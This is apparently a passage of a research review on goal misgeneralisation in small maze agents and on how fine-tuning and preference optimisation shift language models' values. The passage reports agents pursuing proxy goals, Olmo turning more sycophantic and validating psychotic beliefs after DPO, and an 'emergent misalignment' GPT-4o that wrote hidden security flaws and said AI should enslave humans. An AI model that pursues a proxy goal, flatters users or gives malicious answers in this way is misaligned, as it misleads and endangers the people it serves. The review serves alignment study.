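Feature weights can predict how small maze-navigating agents behave in new situations, and a short description of an agent's training is often enough to estimate its weights. In a May 2026 study, Brown and Young trained 298 such agents to reach coloured shapes, then had each one choose between objects that were mostly absent from its training. A model with 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all the agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88 percent of the clear cases. It distinguished between agents using only the list of objects in each one's training.

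### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the training rewarded. Rohin Shah proposed the name, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which he co-wrote, stresses that it can happen even if the reward is correct. In CoinRun, the coin was worth 10 points throughout and nothing else earned any. But in training, "go to the coin" and "go right" led to the same place, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

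An agent can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means. In another of these experiments, the agent earned points for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys always helped. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half the keys.

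Langosco and colleagues expected agents to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the real goal, or that the agents encounter more often. This explains the results after the fact, but predicting what a new agent will pursue requires knowing which features its network learns most easily and what it has already learned. Brown and Young set out to measure both.

### Twenty-four objects and 276 choices

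The mazes were 8-by-8 grids in which each square had a 20 percent chance of being a wall. The agent received the maze as a small colour picture and had to reach a goal object, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training. Others had a second stage that continued training the network from the first stage, usually with a different goal. In some runs the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

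The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour, green, and two more shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in mazes with each pair and recorded how often it reached one object, the other, or neither.

They then gave every object an Elo score for each agent, with "neither" fixed at zero. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would prefer in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. A single ranking therefore describes most of each agent's choices. However, the scores come from about 200 other choices by the same agent, so they don't show whether anyone could have predicted its preferences from its training.

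### What the agents came to favour

Brown and Young measured how much a feature mattered by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape usually outweighed colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross much preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only a little about diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest effect, and agents with black goals chose by shape.

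Values learned early in training also persisted through later training. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. After the second stage it favoured crosses, but it still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agent value that feature more and learn the new one less strongly. For example, an agent that had learned to reach a red object of another shape and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up favouring. When the goals had no feature in common, the order had no strong effect.

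### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences by simulating the training on a much smaller scale. Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. The simulation replaces them with a list of ten numbers, w, and gives an object with features φ the value

V = φ·Sw

Here φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. The saliency matrix S controls how fast the agent learns to value each feature. The product Sw lists the feature weights, so an object's value is the weight on its colour plus the weight on its shape. A logit choice rule turns the values into choice rates, where reaching neither object has a value of zero.

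To simulate a stage of training, the method changes w in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = Π + τh(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π)

Π is the simulated probability that the agent reaches its goal. The term h(Π) is largest when that probability is one half, and τ sets how much it counts. Without this term, the goal's value would go on growing for as long as training lasted. If the maze has no distractor, the direction and speed of each change are given by the gradient

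∇J = (1 − τV) × Π(1 − Π) × Sᵀφ

The first factor reaches zero when V = 1/τ, and training stops there. Fine-tuning with a penalty has the same optimum when the reward is 1 and the reference policy reaches the goal half the time. But the reference stays the same in every stage, so an agent's past affects its later training only through the starting value of w.

The last factor, Sᵀφ, doesn't change during a stage, so w moves in a straight line until it meets the plane φ·Sw = 1/τ, which contains every w that gives the goal its full value. The line meets the plane at a right angle. Training therefore projects w onto the plane, moving it to the nearest point that will do:

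new w = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

In the coding example, several sets of weights fitted the same fine-tuning equally well. This rule picks the set that requires the smallest change in w.

Suppose the three features are cross, diamond and red, in that order. Let S be a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 2 and 1, let 1/τ be 5, and let w start at zero.

1. The first goal is a red cross, so φ = (1, 0, 1) and Sᵀφ = (2, 0, 1), which has a squared length of 5. The goal's value has to rise from 0 to 5, so w moves by 5/5 of (2, 0, 1), to (2, 0, 1). The feature weights Sw are (4, 0, 1).
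2. The second goal is a red diamond, so φ = (0, 1, 1) and Sᵀφ = (0, 2, 1), which again has a squared length of 5. The diamond is already worth 1 because it is red, so its value has to rise by only 4. The numbers in w move by 4/5 of (0, 2, 1), to (2, 1.6, 1.8), and the feature weights become (4, 3.2, 1.8).

| Training | Weight on cross | Weight on diamond | Weight on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
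| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Both goals at once | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The second row shows all three findings. Shape outweighs colour, and the ratio is 4 to 1 in the first stage because S counts twice, once when training changes w and again when w is turned into weights. The weight on crosses stays at 4 while the agent learns about diamonds. The weight on red grows from 1 to 1.8, and the weight on diamonds reaches only 3.2 instead of the 4 it would have reached without the first stage. If the second goal had been a blue diamond, its value would have started at 0 and the weight on diamonds would have reached the full 4.

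If we assume that green has no weight, we can predict the choice between a green cross and a green diamond, which neither stage of training included. The agent trained in both stages should pick the cross 69 percent of the time when it reaches either object, although its latest training rewarded only the diamond. An agent trained on the red diamond alone should pick the cross about 2 percent of the time.

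The fitted values are less tidy than those in the example. Brown and Young estimated τ at 0.70, so a goal's full value is about 1.4 and a simulated agent reaches it 81 percent of the time. In their S, diamonds have less influence than crosses. They estimated that 67 percent of the value a red cross gains in training goes to its shape, compared with 44 percent for a red diamond. This matches the two agents described earlier, one of which went by shape and the other by colour.

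The off-diagonal entries of S allow training on one feature to change the weight on another. According to the fitted matrix, training on a red diamond also makes circles more attractive, by nearly a fifth as much as it does the red diamond itself. No agent had a circle as its goal, but circles and diamonds may look alike to the network at the pictures' low resolution.

### Why early values last

In the simulation, the weight on crosses survives because the second-stage mazes contain no crosses, so an agent that likes crosses loses no reward. New features gain less weight when the new goal shares a feature with the old goal, because the shared feature already makes the new goal partly attractive and learning stops once the goal is attractive enough.

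Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The standard explanation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, is that the light already predicts the food, so the tone adds nothing to the prediction. Brown and Young point out that their simulated agents learn in much the same way.

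Another possible explanation is that early training damages a network's ability to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that training too much on an agent's first interactions can ruin the rest of its learning. Researchers first blamed overfitting to the early data, but according to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work has focused on measurable causes inside the network, such as neurons that stop responding.

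Brown and Young consider their results consistent with this research, but their simulation reproduces the results without any such damage. Also, a general loss of the ability to learn should weaken new values whether or not the two goals overlap. But in the experiments, new features gained much less value when the goals overlapped, as the projection rule predicts.

If the simulation is right, further training removes an old value only when that value interferes with the task being trained. When the maze contains a second object as a distractor, the gradient has an extra term that lowers the weights on that object's features. Adding crosses as distractors to the second-stage mazes should therefore reduce the agent's attraction to crosses, while more training on diamonds alone would leave it unchanged.

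The same principle can prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. In those levels, an agent that only ran to the right would often miss its reward.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are too rare to help. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, where the highest possible score is 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any score within 0.02 of the best average could produce this mouse. The mouse will do badly after training if the cheese is usually somewhere else.

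Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to have an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, where the policy scores far below the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then keep getting mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They proved that if this process brings the worst-case regret to within 0.02 of its minimum, the mouse's average score on any mix of the available mazes will be within 0.02 of the best possible, provided that it can see the whole maze. In practice, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. They also work only if developers can create situations that expose the wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them.

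### Comparison with other descriptions

Brown and Young compared their model with several alternatives. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted choice rates, so lower numbers are better. For the first column, they fitted each model to three quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest. For the other two columns, they tested each model on a kind of training that was missing from the data used to fit it.

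| Model | Fitted numbers | New training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order-blind (treats both stages as simultaneous) | 57 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Quadratic (adds interactions between pairs of features) | 67 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal S (training on one feature can't affect another) | 12 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
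| Memoryless (uses only the last stage) | 57 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The most impressive result is for agents trained in two stages. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, so it had no examples of a second stage's effects, yet its error was half that of the equal-chance guess. The memoryless model did considerably worse, which confirms that an agent's latest goal is not enough to predict its behaviour.

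The evidence that order matters is weaker. On new training histories, the order-blind model was worse by only 0.002, which is less than the standard error of either figure. This may be because order has little effect on the weights. In the last row of the worked example, training on both goals at once gives weights of 3.3, 3.3 and 1.7, close to the 4, 3.2 and 1.8 from training on them in sequence. If the goals share no features, the simulated weights are the same either way. Brown and Young did find real effects of order when they compared agents directly. These effects account for little of the overall variation, and the researchers say their model may not capture them fully.

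The shared model uses only 57 numbers for 298 agents, and its error is 0.151. Fitting separate feature weights to each agent's own choices takes 2,980 numbers and gives an error of 0.125 on the same data, the lowest that any model can reach by adding up the weights of an object's features. The shared model therefore achieves 89 percent of the possible improvement over equal chances. Even the 12-number version with a diagonal S achieves most of that improvement.

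A separate score for every object and every agent reduces the error further, to 0.092, but requires 7,152 numbers. Some of that gain may come from fitting noise, and some from combinations of colour and shape that a sum of weights can't represent. It is unclear how much such interactions matter. The quadratic model did better than the plain diagonal model, but Brown and Young gave it a diagonal S to keep it small and did not test interactions together with the full matrix.

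The model's accuracy also depends on whether the calculation includes runs in which the agent reached neither object. The model predicted the right object in 87.7 percent of clear cases with those runs and 79.0 percent without them. Its prediction for each pair is the same in both calculations, so the difference must come from which pairs count as clear. If an agent reaches one object in 3 percent of runs and the other in 1 percent, the two are nearly tied, but leaving out the other runs makes it a 75 to 25 preference. The model is therefore better at predicting which objects an agent will pursue than at ranking those it mostly ignores.

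### Random seeds and hidden features

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and other random parts of training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that changing the seed alone can change what an agent pursues. They followed up an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour seemed to outweigh shape, the opposite of Brown and Young's result.

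Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a simpler version, changing only the seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, which the network receives as separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the yellow line through the red channel, where a green line doesn't show up as a match, and that others had learned to use the green channel, where it does.

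An observer who fitted weights on "yellow" and "line" would thus have the wrong list of features. Brown and Young avoided this problem because their red, green and blue each used exactly one channel, so the colours they named were the ones their networks received. An observer of a more complicated system may not start with such a list.

Brown and Young's general findings don't depend much on the choice of seed, because they average over many similar training histories. A forecast for a single agent is less certain, because part of the gap between the shared model and the weights fitted to each agent may come from the seeds, and no description of the training goals could remove that part. Rare exceptions are even harder to predict. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

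The numbers in S may not apply to other systems either. All of Brown and Young's agents had the same training algorithm and the same kind of network, which earlier research had found to favour shape over colour. They solved one type of maze and had at most two stages of training. Every object combined one colour and one shape, which suits a model that adds up separate weights. The mathematics would work with other features, but someone would have to identify them and train enough agents to estimate how they affect one another.

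The weights also describe the agents' behaviour without showing how their networks choose actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked for the agent's goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze-solving networks. In CoinRun, the obvious place to look would be the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent kept running right and went through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's utility function would have expected it to stop at the wall.

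## How do language models' measured values move during post-training?

Supervised fine-tuning usually moves a language model's measured values the most. Preference optimisation can also move them a long way, but mainly when the replies it rewards express different values from those it penalises. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards hardly moved them in Olmo 3, an open model. Many values also move together, so listing a separate weight for each value can make one change look like dozens.

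Brown and Young could forecast a maze agent's weights because they knew the goal of each training stage. A language model's training data can't be described so briefly, so researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and ask each one the same questions.

### Stances on political topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, during post-training. Each checkpoint answered 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The paper defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance over that topic's 50 questions.

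Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between two checkpoints:

M = v(later checkpoint) − v(earlier checkpoint)

Drift time is the fraction of a training stage that passes before the average comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest level in that stage. If a stage lasts 1,000 steps and neutral answers level off after 90 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

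Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think the model learned to answer neutrally from WildChat because many of its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tends to be neutral, and learned a tendency to agree from Alpaca.

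They then applied three preference optimisation methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic method, which uses a reward model and a penalty; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
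|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal to no drift. All nine are smaller than the 0.38 change from WildChat, but they go in the same direction, and some are not negligible. For example, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27.

### Preference data that disagree about values

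The chosen and rejected replies in such datasets often differ in style or tone but take the same stance. The formula for the penalised optimum then predicts no change in stance, because replies with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as before training. To test whether the data explained the small drifts, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The supporting reply was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset and always the rejected one in the other.

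When the preferred responses in the training data supported immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's probability of supporting it by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, PPO again had almost no effect. DPO moved the model part of the way towards opposition, which was rare at the start, but did not make it the model's main stance.

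Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already favours. But a fixed change in utility could produce the same pattern, because drift magnitude is calculated from probabilities. For example, adding 3 to a stance's log odds raises its probability from 40 to 93 percent, but only from 2 to 29 percent if the stance starts out unlikely.

The gap between PPO and DPO is harder to explain with the formula. The two methods have the same best policy if they use the same penalty and the reward model fits the comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty, and PPO did move the model further when they reduced β, the penalty's size. PPO also learns only from the policy's own replies, so if the model nearly always answers neutrally, PPO has few other replies to reward. With DPO, they report that a smaller β produced less drift, whereas the formula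 predicts more drift for a fully trained policy. β also scales DPO's updates, so the runs with a smaller β may have ended further from their optimum.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily further training overwrites a value. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B on eleven mixtures of these answers, producing versions that ranged from almost always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly balanced mixture, brought every version to an even split. DPO on a balanced mixture changed each version little. DPO brought an extreme version to an even split only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other party.

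This difference arises because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the answer rates in its data, whatever its earlier tendencies, while DPO adjusts those tendencies according to a reward. If half the comparisons favour each party, the rewards cancel and the tendencies stay the same.

All the methods also exaggerated imbalances in their training data when the model answered immediately, but its answers stayed close to the training mixture when it reasoned first.

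### Olmo's 265 values

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), followed a much longer list of values through the training of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers have published its checkpoints and training data. A longer account of the project, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026), describes the method. Each of 43,960 queries implicitly sets two of 265 values against each other. For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 example replies, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A language model used these examples to judge how far Olmo's reply favoured each value, and the value it favoured more won the comparison. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry score for each value at each checkpoint.

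Scores of this kind describe some models much better than others. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used a similar method on a more detailed list of values. Its scores correctly predicted 88.1 percent of held-out comparisons for Grok 4 but only 62.4 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would get 50 percent.

Olmo's ranking of values changed most during its final round of supervised fine-tuning and during DPO. Supervised fine-tuning included examples written to teach safety, and it raised values such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO reversed much of this by lowering safety-related values. It also raised others, such as "goal orientation" and "luxury", and Olmo began to validate users' psychotic beliefs. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. The researchers suggest this is because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

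### Forecasting the changes from the data

Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of DPO without running it. The method has four steps:

1. Use the example replies to find a direction in the network's internal activity for each value.
2. For each training comparison, subtract the activity on the rejected reply from the activity on the chosen one.
3. Measure how far this difference points along each value's direction, and average the results over the dataset.
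4. Predict that the values with the highest averages will rise most, relative to the others.

The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. One percent of the training data was enough to give similar predictions.

Most of the measured change in Olmo's values after DPO probably reflected the model refusing less often. For some values, the example replies that favour the value most strongly are refusals. A model shows respect for "intellectual property rights", for instance, by declining to reproduce a copyrighted text. Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable example replies that refuse, and found that values with high scores tended to move together. They concluded that their method had probably detected the fall in refusals and not 265 separate changes.

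A rough model of the shift therefore needs only one fitted number:

change in the score of value i ≈ c × (refusal score of value i)

where c is negative if the model refuses less. The refusal scores come from the questions, not from the model, so they don't use up any of the fit. Knowing them doesn't reveal whether c will be positive or negative, though, and the forecast from internal activity did predict that.

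A model's behaviour can be described with a separate weight for each value or with a single weight on refusing, and the two descriptions make different predictions. Suppose further training lowers the model's weight on refusing and changes nothing else, so it starts to reproduce song lyrics on request and to give teenagers advice meant for adults. Someone using separate weights would conclude that the model now cares less about copyright and less about children, and would expect it to credit fewer quotations when it helps with an essay. Someone using a single weight on refusing would expect it to credit quotations as before, because crediting a quotation doesn't involve a refusal.

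To separate the two, the researchers built a second set of queries that avoided refusals. The changes in value scores still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so the shared factor is probably broader than refusal, something like general caution. The models' internal activity also showed a second shared direction, from emotion to logic. A utility function with a few such weights may predict a model's behaviour about as well as one with 265, and would be less likely to fit noise.

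Forecasts of this kind can get even the direction of the change wrong. In one dataset of safety comparisons, the chosen replies were safer than the rejected ones, but training Olmo on this dataset made it less safe. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, even the chosen replies were much less safe than those Olmo was already giving. A comparison of two replies doesn't determine how either should rank against a third that the model would have preferred to both.

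### Why the two studies disagree about DPO

Both studies found large changes in supervised fine-tuning, but DPO moved Olmo's values much more than it moved political stances in *Value Drifts*. One likely reason is the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo's DPO data include 125,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply always comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that comparisons like these produced strong gains in mathematics and coding. But strong and weak models differ in more than skill, and Olmo's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on these comparisons alone raised sycophantic agreement more than training only on comparisons that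 a GPT model had judged.

The two studies also measured different things, and a model can comply with more harmful requests without changing its stance on abortion. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a utility function for gambles to Olmo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic change in attitude to risk from DPO or reinforcement learning. Olmo's DPO stage did change how readily the model refused requests, which also suggests that the measured effect of post-training depends on the measure used.

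The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Neutral answers and refusals are both ways to avoid giving users what they asked for. Every preference-optimisation run in the earlier table reduced neutral answers, and Olmo's DPO reduced refusals. Both results would make sense if preference data generally favour replies that engage directly with the request.

### Weights on being informative and being kind

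Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute and their collaborators tracked a much shorter list of weights, which psychologists had already used to describe people. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models scenarios in which, for example, someone asks how their cake tasted. The prompt states the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and offers eight possible remarks, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The utility of a remark u when the true opinion is s is

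U(u) = ω_inf × log P(s | u) + ω_soc × E[stars | u] + ω_pre × log P(φ | u)

and the model chooses u with a probability proportional to exp(αU). The three terms are:

- **Informational:** how likely a listener who hears the remark is to infer the true opinion.
- **Social:** how many stars the listener will think the cake deserves, on average.
- **Presentational:** how well the remark conveys the impression the speaker wants to give of their own priorities. That impression is φ, which runs from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative.

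The number α measures how closely choices follow utility.

Suppose the cake deserves one star and the presentational weight is zero. With illustrative numbers for how a listener interprets three remarks, the utilities are:

| Remark | Listener's probability of one star | Stars the listener expects | Utility if ω_inf = 0.6, ω_soc = 0.4 | Utility if both are 0.5 | Utility if ω_inf = 0.4, ω_soc = 0.6 |
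|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −0.84 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

A speaker who mostly wants to inform calls the cake terrible, and one who mostly wants to please calls it amazing. If the speaker weights both goals equally, the indirect remark is best, and people also tend to choose it when they want to be both honest and kind.

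In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and colleagues (2025) fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On held-out data, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, an easy baseline to beat. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good moved the weights in the expected directions, and much further than the same instructions move people. Murthy and colleagues see this as a sign that prompts can easily push models to abandon one aim for another.

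Murthy and colleagues tracked the weights while training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference optimisation, much as in *Value Drifts*. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher informational weight than HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on harmlessness and led to a higher social weight.

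The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama throughout, and training on the same data did not make the two converge. We'd expect this if preference optimisation adds a reward to the model's existing tendencies. The choice of method mattered most for φ. PPO moved all four of its runs towards about 0.7, while DPO moved Qwen almost to 1 and left Llama more balanced. The PPO runs all shared one reward model, trained on parts of both datasets, so this difference may reflect that reward model more than PPO itself.

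The three terms come from earlier research on people, so nobody could add another to explain an awkward result. But the test is narrow, because the weights describe a choice among eight stock remarks. Murthy and colleagues had technical difficulties when they tried to extend the method to open-ended replies.

### Teaching one value changes others

If each value had an independent weight, developers could raise one without changing the others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to do this for 15 values in eight open models. They searched existing preference data for pairs in which only one reply expressed a given value, and used DPO to train the model to prefer that reply. They then counted how often the value appeared in the model's writing on 212 political issues.

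Training a model for one value usually raised related values too. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, although the training data did not come only from safety datasets. Training for creativity reduced refusals, even more than training for violence or deception did. Training for any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more validating of the user. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

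These side effects come from models that also had an instruction to express the value in their prompt, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of them. For models that had already had post-training, the instruction did most of the work:

| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
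| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

The figures show how often the target value appeared, averaged over the 15 values. A weaker penalty strengthened the effect. Creativity appeared in 10 percent of replies when β was 0.9 and in 51 percent when β was 0.01. This pattern fits the formula better than the DPO result in *Value Drifts* does.

The data could explain some of the links between values. If the more creative of two replies is usually also the more compliant one, rewarding creativity also rewards compliance. The network may also represent the two values in similar ways, so that changing one changes the other. Brown and Young's maze agents showed an effect like this when training on diamonds made circles more attractive to them.

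Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these links on a larger scale. They trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and tested how each round of training changed the models' adherence to 66 values in 11,188 dilemmas. They scored a rise in adherence as the share of the remaining gap to 100 percent that training closed. For example, if a model sided with honesty in 60 percent of dilemmas before training and 80 percent afterwards, the score is 0.5.

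The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would raise the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects. Similarity in the network's internal activity, when it processed replies for and against each value, predicted the effects much better. Its correlation was 0.45, about half of the 0.89 that the researchers estimated as the ceiling for this kind of prediction. A developer who picks feature weights by their names, and expects training to move only the ones it targets, will often be wrong about which others move.

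## Can changed feature weights explain broad effects of narrow fine-tuning?

Changed feature weights explain part of the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning. If training on one kind of bad behaviour raises the weight on harmfulness in general, a model should also behave badly on unrelated topics, and many models do. But the effect is stronger on prompts that resemble the training data, and sometimes appears only on them, so no single set of feature weights describes a model's behaviour on all prompts.

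### Insecure code and malicious answers

Jan Betley and colleagues released the best-known example of narrow fine-tuning with broad effects in February 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

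The rate depends heavily on the questions. The 20 percent comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), a co-author of the paper, reports that control models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Other control models showed little or none after training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching a security class. The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so its misalignment differs from the fall in refusals that accounted for much of the change in Olmo's values.

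Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without code by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

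### A general weight and a coding weight

To express this with feature weights, suppose an assistant chooses between a harmful and a harmless reply to each prompt, and that

log odds of the harmful reply = w_general + w_coding × (1 if the prompt is about code, 0 otherwise)

The assistant starts with weights of −5 and 0, so it picks the harmful reply 0.7 percent of the time. To make it write insecure code 80 percent of the time, training has to raise the sum of the two weights by 6.4.

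| Where the increase goes | General weight | Coding weight | Insecure code | Harmful replies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All to the coding weight | −5 | 6.4 | 80% | 0.7% |
| Half to each | −1.8 | 3.2 | 80% | 14% |
| All to the general weight | 1.4 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The training data contain only coding prompts, so the last three rows fit them equally well. Changing the coding weight alone would have been enough to fit the data. The observed rate of 20 percent implies that a little over half the increase went to the general weight, but this share is inferred from the same rate it is meant to explain. The projection rule from the maze experiments would split the increase evenly if training could change both weights equally easily, but nobody has measured whether it can in GPT-4o.

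Evans gives much the same explanation without the formula. Insecure code is unlikely from a well-behaved assistant and more likely from a malicious one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only when coding would be enough to fit the data, but nothing in the data discourages malice elsewhere.

### What the teaching control implies about features

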